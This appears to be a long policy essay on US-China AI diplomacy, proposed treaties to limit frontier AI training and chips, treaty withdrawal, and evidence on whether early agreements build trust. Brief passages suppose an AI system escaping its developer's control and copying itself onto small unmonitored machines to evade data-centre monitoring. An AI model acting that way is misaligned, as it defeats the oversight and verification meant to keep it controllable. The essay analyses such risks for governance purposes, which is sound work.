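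McGuire thinks China will not accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up. He puts the American lead at eight months and estimates that much tighter export controls on chips could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then fear American systems enough to accept limits on its own in exchange for limits on them. In this form of issue linkage, the United States would use the controls as leverage but would not relax them as part of the deal.

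McGuire mentions "modest constraints" on American capabilities, but a government with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept even those. He also says an agreement today would be impossible to verify, yet he expects China to comply later because it would fear detection by superior American models. He does not explain how the models would find a hidden laboratory. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, says in the aisafetychina newsletter that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had defined. A deal that China made from weakness might look like that kind of arrangement.

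It is also uncertain how much Beijing would concede in return for chips. Washington allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence. But Beijing held up purchases for fear of becoming dependent on American technology, according to the DigiChina forum, and Bessent still reported few orders in November. This weakens any plan to trade chips for a red line. But Beijing objected strongly when Washington moved to cut off the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so those companies evidently still want the best chips. Lee sees a split between security officials, who want Chinese chips, and AI firms, which want any chips that work. An American offer would therefore appeal only to the firms.

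Triolo disputes the value of pressure altogether. He argues in the DigiChina forum that each new control invites retaliation, for instance through China's hold on rare earth minerals, and creates no stable leverage. The events of November do little to settle the question. Xi still met Trump three days after the new restrictions, which suggests that controls and safety talks can proceed side by side, as McGuire and the Brookings authors hope. The restrictions brought no visible concession in that time, but three days is too short to judge their effect.

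### Proposals for the next agreement

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and take its principle to the UN. He also wants Washington and Beijing to agree on detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risks of AI in nuclear systems. Since he thinks a total ban on AI in these systems is unrealistic, the two sides would have to decide which uses are acceptable.

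The first direction would require no new concession from the United States or China, because they have already accepted the principle. The second is much harder because each side would have to discuss how its own command systems work, which neither would want to reveal to a rival. McGuire doubts that the nuclear statement can serve as a template for limits on AI development, because those limits would restrain what China can build. Sun's plan for nuclear systems partly avoids this objection, since it concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how capable the models are. For the same reason, it would do little about self-copying systems.

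The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted to start with the hard subject. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, urged the two governments to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced AI. It argued that this requires self-interest but not trust, since an uncontrolled system could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power as well as American security. It proposed five results:

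- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on slowing down, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The September summit produced a version of the first and a continuing dialogue with a date, though neither government said the dialogue would cover slowing down. There is no sign of the other three. Two weeks before the summit, Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank noted that his statement leaves room for a different answer if China were willing to pause, and recommended asking Beijing directly. Washington would risk little by asking, and if neither government asks, each can keep citing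 the other as its reason not to slow down.

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, supports talks but warns against signing anything binding. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage for five powers. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, while the others had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The second example is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. R Street argues that AI resembles both cases because a research programme that follows the rules looks the same as one that breaks them.

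The naval example is the weaker of the two. Japan left openly, and R Street itself says the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, so the example mainly shows that parties should plan for a member's exit. Secret cheating is the more serious problem for AI. It supports R Street's advice wherever inspectors could not tell compliance from violation, but it does not rule out limits on things that outsiders can check. Governments can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, although these are imperfect indicators of what a model can do and R Street says AI has no equivalent of tonnage. R Street would accept crisis channels modelled on the Cold War hotline, so it agrees with the Center for American Progress on the first step, but they agree on little after that.

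### Whether the steps have become harder

The first step, in 2024, was the only one of the four in which both governments stated a limit on the use of AI. The next two set up talks and a channel, which are confidence-building measures and require less of the two governments. The Shenzhen understanding would go further than the nuclear statement if Bessent described it correctly. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one" and that neither country would give up the advantages of AI anywhere else in its armed forces. A real rule on major military actions would prove him wrong, but the Shenzhen understanding does not, because it is unwritten and its main term is undefined.

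None of the four steps limited a capability or required either country to stop training a model, delay a release or dismantle a weapon. The only capability limits around the time of the Shenzhen meeting were the chip restrictions, which the United States imposed alone and China opposed.

The history only modestly supports the trust-building claim. The Geneva talks may have helped produce the nuclear statement, but no formal talks followed for almost two years. Talks resumed under a different American president, and fear of Mythos explains the renewed interest better than anything agreed in 2024. McGuire told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

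There is also little sign yet that the agreements have reduced pressure to go further. Days after Shenzhen, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Still, the timing of the "joint guardrails" announcement was convenient for Trump. He had just replaced the White House cyber director because of growing technology outages, and a promise without details lets him say he is acting.

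The incident channel could provide better evidence of whether the two governments can trust each other. If an American or Chinese AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged something in the other country, the developer would first have to tell its own government. That government could then report the incident promptly, even though doing so would hurt the company's reputation. A prompt report would give the other government a reason to believe later ones, and officials on both sides would have handled a real case together.

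## Proposed AI treaties: a framework convention and a superintelligence agreement

Two published proposals would limit what developers may build, unlike the steps that Washington and Beijing have taken since 2024. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas recommend a framework convention that would cover most AI issues and leave many specific limits for later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the full text of a treaty on a single subject, with numerical limits from the start. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

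### How the ozone treaties became stricter

The best-known success of a framework convention is the protection of the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but restricted no chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted immediate limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. The European Community favoured a different kind of limit. The two sides could not agree, so they settled for a resolution calling for a protocol on CFCs, if possible by 1987.

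Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, less than four months after the convention did.

The parties could then tighten the protocol without starting again. A two-thirds majority could speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list, and its decision bound every party without further ratification. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for CFCs forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical required a formal amendment, which each country had to ratify. The parties last did this in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but also warm the climate.

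Trade rules gave outsiders a reason to join. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, after 1990, money from a common fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Negotiators linked ozone to trade and aid without adding a second environmental problem to the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that no country has withdrawn from either ozone agreement.

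The two-step form probably explains only part of the success. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible.

### Why the climate treaties took longer

Governments also used a framework convention for climate change, but results came much more slowly. The 1992 convention aimed to prevent dangerous warming but set no binding cuts. In 1995 the parties gave themselves two years to negotiate targets for industrial countries, and they met the deadline with the Kyoto Protocol. But the protocol didn't take effect until 2005, eleven years after the convention did, and the United States never ratified it.

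The Paris Agreement took effect in 2016 and lets each country choose its own target. New national plans were due in February 2025, but by September only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one, as Finke notes. Progress under the 1992 biodiversity convention was also slow. Two of its protocols took effect ten and twenty-one years after the convention did, so the quick progress on ozone looks like the exception.

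Negotiators met their deadlines for both the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, so a timetable can evidently lead to a treaty text, but it cannot make countries join. Kyoto was harder for countries to join because fossil fuels were part of nearly every industry, whereas companies could replace the CFCs covered by Montreal at a modest cost.

Advanced AI resembles CFCs because only a few companies develop it, and even fewer make the chips. Economically, it is closer to fossil fuels. A refrigerator manufacturer could switch to another coolant, but an AI developer barred from training a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

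### The case against separate AI treaties

Villalobos and Maas call an approach piecemeal if each treaty regulates one isolated problem and doesn't provide for further agreements. They expect such treaties to divide AI law between rival groups. The United States and its allies might agree on mild safety rules that protected their lead. China might respond by organising developing countries around stricter rules and a right to share in AI's benefits. A framework convention could begin with duties vague enough for both groups to accept and guarantee every member a place in later negotiations.

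They also worry that a detailed treaty could fix the wrong rules for decades, whereas protocols could wait for better evidence.

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments will do only the vague minimum a framework convention asks of them, and that others will join the convention but refuse the protocols. Nele Matz-Lück, a legal scholar they cite, argues that governments resort to a framework when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be difficult too. A weak convention might even create an illusion of regulation and crowd out better solutions, which is a version of the pressure-relief claim.

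Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid framework convention. It would have a wide scope but would set detailed duties, and ways of checking them, wherever states already agree. It would also list protocols that members had to negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Countries that complied could get better access to markets or to the benefits of AI. The detailed duties would include some red lines, including a ban on highly advanced systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend.

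States agree on less than this plan requires. Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but these are non-binding and contain no prohibitions. Their evidence of an emerging consensus on prohibitions comes mainly from researchers' proposals and the European Union's AI law. Human control of nuclear launch is the only one of the six candidate red lines that the United States and China have accepted in a joint public statement. A hybrid convention negotiated now might consist of that rule and a long list of general duties.

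One of their examples of a hybrid is the Basel Convention of 1989, which set detailed rules for shipping hazardous waste but left the difficult issue, liability for damage, to a later protocol. Governments adopted the protocol in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

A shared framework would not necessarily prevent rival groups either. Nearly every country joined the climate convention, but they then divided over the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal Protocol shows another way to avoid locking in rules too early. It set specific cuts at once but let the parties change the numbers by vote. A treaty on a single AI red line could do the same.

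### The Council of Europe's convention and Guterres's call

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty, a framework convention, covers AI systems from design to retirement. The negotiations took eighteen months, and the United States, Japan and Israel also took part, according to Javadi in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*.

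The convention exempts AI systems used for national security. Each country can also choose whether to apply it directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. Javadi writes that the United States wanted this choice and might have left the talks without it. The convention only asks each country to assess whether any uses of AI need a ban or moratorium. Villalobos and Maas add that it exempts activities before a system is released and that most of its duties repeat existing law.

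These rules would cover hardly any of the candidate red lines. Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons are matters of national security, while self-copying systems and superintelligence would probably emerge in private laboratories before release. Some of the gaps exist because the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence. But the United States insisted on flexibility for companies even in talks mostly with its allies, and at the United Nations it would also be negotiating with China and Russia.

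Javadi prefers a strong UN treaty with fewer members to a weak one that everybody joins, hoping that more countries would join later. Such a treaty could work for police use of AI, for instance, because each member can protect its own citizens. It would do little to prevent superintelligence if the countries with the leading developers stayed out.

In Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, The Times of Israel reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not say that the framework should be legally binding. A year is short but could be enough for a general text, since governments negotiated the climate convention in about fifteen months.

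Guterres also asked for "independent and credible oversight", which would be much harder to agree on so quickly. An overseer would need access to companies' models and data centres, and President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes that unlikely. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for oversight.

If governments meet the deadline, the most likely result is a set of principles, with specific limits added later. Guterres's request does not include the detailed duties that Villalobos and Maas consider essential.

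### The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce such a system, so their draft limits the computing power and research used to make one. It measures training by the number of calculations performed, and chips by comparison with the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.

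| Subject | Main terms of the draft |
|---|---|
| Training new models | A ban above 10^24 calculations, and prior approval between 10^22 and 10^24 |
| Further training of existing models | A ban above 10^23 calculations |
| Existing chips | All clusters more powerful than 16 H100s in declared facilities within 120 days |
| New chips | Monitoring from the factory onwards, and no production where monitoring is impossible |
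| Use of chips | Continuous checks at declared facilities, and a shutdown of chips that inspectors cannot check |
| Research | Limits on work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that makes the agreement harder to verify |
| Suspected violations | Up to 20 special inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours |
| Enforcement | Sanctions first, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

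The ban on training starts at an amount of computing power that some developers had already exceeded. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times the permitted amount. Companies could keep running such models but could not train them much further. Narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could get exemptions.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The thresholds could therefore change without a new treaty, as limits did under the Montreal Protocol, provided that neither country objected.

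The special inspections also need the council's consensus. As written, this would let China and the United States each veto inspections on their own territory. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft relies more on intelligence services, whose monitoring the parties may not obstruct, and on protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also be present at declared sites, but the worst violations would probably happen elsewhere.

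### Which provisions depend on each other

If governments adopted only the ban on training above 10^24 calculations, without a way to track chips, neither country could tell whether the other was observing it. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to reach that total, so small clusters are an unlikely way to break the ban, but 1,600 chips would need only about a week. They think data centres with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find but are unsure about those with 1,000.

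The draft also covers chip production, because a list of existing chips would soon be incomplete as factories make more. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. But knowing where chips are does not show how they are being used, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slow connections in facilities that only run existing models.

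The limit on training would also weaken if research continued freely. Better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10^22 calculations would produce a system as capable as one that takes 10^24 now. The draft allows anyone to do a run of up to 10^22 without permission, and sixteen H100s could finish one that size in about a week. New methods of training across many small, scattered clusters would also make violations much harder to find.

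These links are a good reason to negotiate the provisions together. A government that accepted the training limit alone would have to trust its rival to comply. If it accepted the limit and the chip checks but left research unrestricted, the agreement would weaken every year.

Although limits on training would depend on a register of chips, governments could keep a register without limiting training, so they might adopt the register first. But a register alone would reveal each government's sensitive facilities to its rival without limiting the rival's AI in return.

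Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft in practice, as happened with nuclear weapons. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1950s and later used its inspectors to check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Provisions that depend on each other therefore need to be in force together but do not have to be in the same document. A single text is the easiest way to keep a limit from taking effect before the means of checking it.

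This reasoning does not support adding unrelated red lines. A register of data centres would not help anyone check whether a drone chooses its own targets, because the drone carries its own small chips. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches would not make training limits easier to enforce. An army could connect an existing model to its missiles without breaking the draft's limits, so governments would need a separate rule against that. If they put that rule in the same treaty, a dispute about missiles could hold up the inspection of data centres.

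Self-copying systems are a closer case because a copy needs computers to run on, and monitoring data centres would leave it fewer places to run undetected. That makes the link substantive, in Haas's sense, rather than merely tactical. But an existing model could still copy itself onto small, unmonitored machines, so a ban on self-copying would need rules beyond data-centre monitoring.

Negotiators might also want to offer concessions on an unrelated issue. The proposal acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead in AI, and it might want something in return. A parallel trade deal taking effect on the same day could provide that without giving trade officials a say in where the training limit is set.

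### A staged path to the full agreement

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement. An appendix describes how governments might work toward it, starting with the United States and China.

1. The two leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments begin tracking chips.
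2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. They put the full agreement into effect with other countries.

Two later stages cover solving the safety problems and then developing superintelligence safely. The paper calls the path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, although it says elsewhere that a staged approach matches the history of arms control.

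Events have not followed this order. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but there is no sign of the promise on cyberattacks or of joint chip tracking.

Most of the difficulty is in the third stage, where the two countries would have to negotiate an end to the race for more capable AI. Before that, they mainly share information. The appendix makes the trust-building claim that each stage reinforces the next. The main text, however, predicts that leaders will act because they have come to understand the danger. If that is right, the early stages would be useful mainly because inspectors and methods would be ready when leaders changed their minds.

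A slow start would also make the full agreement harder to enforce. The paper estimates that, as training methods improve, the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls by two-thirds a year. If sixteen H100s is the right threshold now, it would fall below a single chip after three years of confidence-building. Past trends may not continue, and limits on research could take effect before the rest of the agreement. But the calculation suggests that the early stages should either take months or include the research limits.

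### Leaving one treaty or several

Finke considers how an agreement of this kind should end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have accepted a limit on computing power for training, and that no country can switch off another's chips. Reputation would then be the main reason to comply.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension if the parties cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the limits |
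| Notice before withdrawal | Twelve months | Four months |
| Duties of a country that leaves | To give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None proposed |

Finke borrows the two-step form of the ozone treaties but changes the order. The Vienna Convention started with research and left limits until later. Under his plan, limits would apply at once, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. He acknowledges a weakness in the fixed term, which is that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race.

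Finke's four-month notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long. The one-year notice period proposed by Scher and colleagues is instead meant to protect the countries that remain, by giving inspectors time to make sure that the departing country cannot build superintelligence.

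A country determined to leave might well refuse to hand over its chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and kept its nuclear programme despite the sanctions that followed. The duty to hand over chips might also discourage governments from joining.

Both proposals deal with a single agreement, but withdrawal works differently when there are several. Under the general law of treaties, a country can withdraw only from a whole treaty unless the text or the other parties allow partial withdrawal. That discourages a government from leaving over one provision it dislikes, but if it leaves anyway, it is released from all the others too.

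Suppose that each of six red lines has a 2% chance a year of causing a dispute that drives out an essential country. A treaty covering one red line would then have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years, compared with about 30% for a treaty covering all six. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the disputes are independent and that no government stays in the larger treaty just to keep the other five rules.

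A framework convention makes it easy for a country to leave one agreement while staying in the rest. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 but remained in the climate convention, so it could still take part in the convention's meetings without being bound by the agreement. Partial exit can be an advantage when red lines are unrelated, because a dispute over one need not end the others, but it is dangerous when provisions depend on each other. For example, a country could leave an agreement on chip inspections and claim to still observe the training limit, and nobody could check whether the claim was true.

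Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to limit their deployed warheads but created no new inspections, because those under START were still running. START expired in December 2009 and its replacement took effect only in February 2011, which left the 2002 treaty without inspections for fourteen months. Little went wrong, because the two countries were already negotiating the replacement and the warhead limit did not apply until the end of 2012. In an AI agreement, a fourteen-month gap would be long enough to train a prohibited model many times.

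Separate treaties can also collapse together if governments link them. Russia had made START II, an agreement to cut long-range missiles, conditional on the survival of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The day after the United States withdrew from that treaty in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

Negotiators of AI treaties could use such conditions deliberately. A training limit and the chip inspections that verify it could start and expire on the same dates, and leaving one could count as leaving both. The rule on nuclear launch would need separate exit terms, so that a government that withdrew from chip inspections would still have to keep humans in control of launching its missiles.

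## Whether early agreements build trust or relieve pressure: models and measurements

The staged path towards a superintelligence agreement assumes that each stage makes governments more ready for the next. Political scientists have modelled how that could happen, and researchers have measured related effects in trade and climate policy.

### What a kept promise reveals

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modelled how rival states can come to trust each other. Each state is either trustworthy, meaning it prefers to keep an agreement if the other side does too, or untrustworthy, meaning it prefers to cheat whatever the other side does. A state knows its own kind but not the other's, and its "trust" is the probability it gives to the other being trustworthy.

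Suppose state A puts that probability at 0.4 for state B. They sign an agreement, and A sees B comply. Trustworthy states comply 95% of the time, since even they make mistakes. If an untrustworthy state would comply with probability c, A's new estimate is:

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × c)

| How often an untrustworthy state would comply | A's trust after B complies | A's trust after B breaks the agreement |
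|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.04 |

If cheating brings no benefit, both kinds of state comply equally often, and A learns nothing from compliance. The 1963 Hotline memorandum and the 2024 American and Chinese statement on nuclear launch come close to this case because they required little of the governments that made them.

Repeated compliance can build trust. If untrustworthy states would comply 60% of the time, and each year's decision were independent, four years of compliance would raise A's trust to 0.81. But a state that plans to cheat later has a reason to comply every year until then, so a long record of keeping an easy promise should raise trust by less than this.

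### How much the first agreement has to matter

Whether a trust of 0.51 is enough depends on what A could lose. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrates Kydd's model with these payoffs.

| | Other side complies | Other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy state complies | 2 | −1 |
| Trustworthy state cheats | 1 | 0 |
| Untrustworthy state complies | 1 | −1 |
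| Untrustworthy state cheats | 2 | 0 |

A trustworthy state with trust t can expect 2t − (1 − t) from complying and t from cheating, so complying is better once t passes 0.5. A would turn down an important agreement at 0.4, barely accept it at 0.51, and accept it easily at 0.76.

In the model, the two states face two agreements in a row. Suppose the first is worth s times as much as the second, and each side starts with a trust of 0.4. An untrustworthy B can cheat at once, which earns it 0.8s on average, but A will not cooperate again. Or B can comply first and cheat later, in which case it loses 0.2s on average in the first agreement and earns 0.8 in the second. Cheating at once is better only if s is above 0.8. By the same method, a trustworthy state will risk the first agreement as long as s is below 4.

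With these payoffs, the first agreement must matter at least four-fifths as much as the second to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy states completely. If it matters only a tenth as much, an untrustworthy state will often keep it and wait for the larger gain from the second. When trust starts at 0.2, the useful range for the first agreement is 0.4 to 0.67. Deeper mistrust therefore calls for a smaller first agreement, but also narrows the useful range.

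Nobody can measure a treaty's value this precisely, and different payoffs would give different limits, but the general point still holds. To build trust, an early agreement must require a concession that a state planning to cheat would be very reluctant to make. The 1987 missile treaty met this condition far better than the Hotline did.

*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* models a tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building long-term trust. One possible reason for this tension, based on the first table, is that if A threatens to punish any breach severely, even an untrustworthy B will nearly always comply, so A learns little about what B would do without the threat. Strict enforcement can make an agreement work, but compliance under it is weak evidence that a later agreement would hold without enforcement.

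### Testing the model on people

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, play the two-round game for money. A computer paired players at random. Each player knew their own type but knew only the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, a half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between one-fifth and twice as much as the second.

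The results were in the direction the model predicts. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was only weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. When the first round was worth twice the second, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

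But they cooperated much less than the model predicted. It predicted that such pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Even when players started with high trust, the cooperation rate peaked at 54%. With low starting trust and intermediate stakes, the pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time. Many players seem to have assumed the worst. Trustworthy players refused to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time when cooperating would have earned them more.

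Diplomats may reason better than students, as the two researchers acknowledge, but diplomats also have to persuade people at home. In *Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun ran two survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the views of people who needed reassurance least, so the signals polarised opinion. A Chinese concession on AI might likewise impress Americans who already favour a deal without persuading sceptics in the Senate.

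### How pressure falls and how it grows

Reassurance helps only with governments that already want the second agreement. Whether a reluctant government comes to want that agreement depends largely on the people putting pressure on it.

Those people can lose interest once the visible harm declines, as fallout did when nuclear tests moved underground. Campaigns may also break up after a partial victory, as donors and volunteers move to other causes. Officials can answer the remaining critics by pointing to the agreement they have just signed. Some governments may have joined the coalition only for the easy part. If seventy countries want a treaty on autonomous weapons and AI cyberattacks, but thirty of them care only about the weapons, a separate weapons treaty leaves forty to press for the rest. The thirty are then in the same position as a state that gains first in a staged trade.

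An early agreement can also create demand for further limits. A treaty body has staff and regular meetings, so its officials can keep putting the next limit on the agenda. Inspectors may develop methods that make a harder limit possible to check. Companies that have paid to comply will often want their competitors to face the same costs, and companies that sell monitoring equipment gain from wider rules.

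These effects depend on the agreement creating something that lasts, such as staff, inspectors or an industry. The 2024 nuclear statement created none of these. A register of AI chips would create all three, even without a limit on training, so it would probably do more for later agreements.

### Regional trade deals and wider tariff cuts

Economists have studied a similar question for decades. They ask whether preferential trade deals, which lower tariffs for a few partners, slow down world trade rounds, which lower tariffs for nearly everyone.

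Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, found from product-level tariffs that the United States cut its general tariffs less on goods it already imported under preferential deals. Karacaovali and Limão (2008), in *The Clash of Liberalizations*, found the same for the European Union in the Uruguay Round, when it cut its tariffs on other goods by almost twice as much. They estimate that the deals kept tariffs on the affected goods about 1.4 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been, when the average tariff on those goods was 4.7%.

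Their explanation is that the EU often gave partners low tariffs in return for cooperation on matters such as migration, drugs and labour standards. If it lowered the tariff for everyone, its partners would lose their advantage, and the EU would lose their cooperation. In 2000 the European Commission argued against cutting sugar price support by about a quarter because African, Caribbean and Pacific countries would lose 250 million euros of income. The effect did not appear when the partner became a full EU member, since the EU could then compensate that country with money.

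Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, found the opposite in 100 industries across ten Latin American countries between 1990 and 2001. When a country with a 15% tariff in an industry gave one partner free access, it tended to cut that tariff for everyone else later by more than three percentage points. High tariffs make preferential deals costly, because buyers switch from cheaper outside suppliers to the favoured partner and the government loses revenue. Cutting the general tariff reduces these losses.

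A government that favoured freer trade might have cut both kinds of tariff for that reason alone. Estevadeordal and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the trading partners' tariff cuts to predict each country's own. They also found no clear effect in customs unions, where members share one external tariff, although a general preference for freer trade should have produced one there too. But when the economist Crivelli reanalysed the data and controlled for industry-wide changes, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. It remained for goods whose tariffs had started above average.

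Later work has narrowed the disagreement without settling it. Kuenzel and Sharma (2021), in *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs*, used worldwide data from 2000 to 2011. When the share of a product's imports coming from preferential partners rose by ten percentage points, the general tariff fell by about 0.4 points. Most of this fall came from countries whose deals covered more policy areas. Large and small importers behaved alike, so market power alone cannot explain why the American and European results differ. However, Kuenzel and Sharma measured imports from preferential partners, whereas Limão looked at the preferences themselves, so their study does not directly replicate Limão's. *Preferential trade agreements*, another study of American imports, found that the deals held back general tariff cuts only for goods that received full preference.

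Most of these results are consistent with each other. A first agreement seems to slow a wider one when the wider one would destroy what members gained from the first. It speeds up the wider agreement when members are left with a burden that only the wider agreement can remove.

Both situations could arise with AI. If Washington gave a few countries easier access to chips in return for safety rules, those countries might oppose a general treaty that gave everyone the same terms, because they would lose their advantage. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, their developers would face competition from unregulated companies elsewhere and would have good reason to lobby for extending the limit. A rule on nuclear launch creates neither problem, since it would not lose value for Washington and Beijing if London and Paris adopted it.

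The comparison has a large gap, however, because these studies measure whether countries extend a concession to more partners, not whether a country that accepts an easy limit later accepts a harder one.

### Starting with the most willing states

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom study agreements that add members one after another, rather than limits. They argue that states can achieve deeper cooperation if they admit members in order of their preferences.

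Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that five states would accept cuts in some dangerous activity of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If all five negotiate by consensus, they settle on 10%, but if the first three begin alone, they settle on 30%. The other two may join later because membership has become valuable. If changes also need consensus, the new members cannot weaken the cut on their own.

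Downs and colleagues tested their argument against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. This evidence cannot show what the same states would have agreed to if they had all started together. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* uses the world trade system, which works by consensus, to examine whether an organisation becomes less able to promote cooperation as it gains members. If it does, the founders should adopt the hard limits before they admit reluctant states, rather than count on tightening them afterwards.

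In AI, the states most willing to join an agreement are mostly not the ones with leading developers. A club that included the Netherlands and South Korea could put some pressure on outsiders by restricting their access to chipmaking equipment and components, but both countries would have to accept losing sales and risking American or Chinese retaliation.

### Crowding out and sequencing in climate policy

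Climate researchers have tested pressure relief among the public more directly. In 2017 Seth Werfel reported survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a randomly chosen group to report how they had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They were then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more to save energy.

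David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found something similar in six experiments published in 2019. Fewer people supported a carbon tax when they were also offered a milder measure, which enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The researchers thought the milder measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. They could remove the effect by disclosing how little the measure would achieve and making the tax seem less costly.

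Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber later found, however, that drawing attention to personal sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Crowding out is therefore possible but does not seem to be usual.

Research on policy sequencing, which looks at governments over many years, supports a more hopeful conclusion. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that subsidies and other support for clean energy create companies that later lobby for stricter climate policy. Most places that had put a price on carbon had adopted such support first. Michael Pahle and colleagues described in 2018 how early measures in Germany and California helped remove obstacles to later ones, for example by making clean technology cheaper.

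Neither kind of evidence is decisive. The experiments assign people to groups at random but measure opinions only over minutes. The sequencing studies follow real policies, but a country that cares about the climate may adopt both subsidies and carbon prices without one causing the other. Both effects could also occur at once, with voters losing interest while a new industry lobbies for more.

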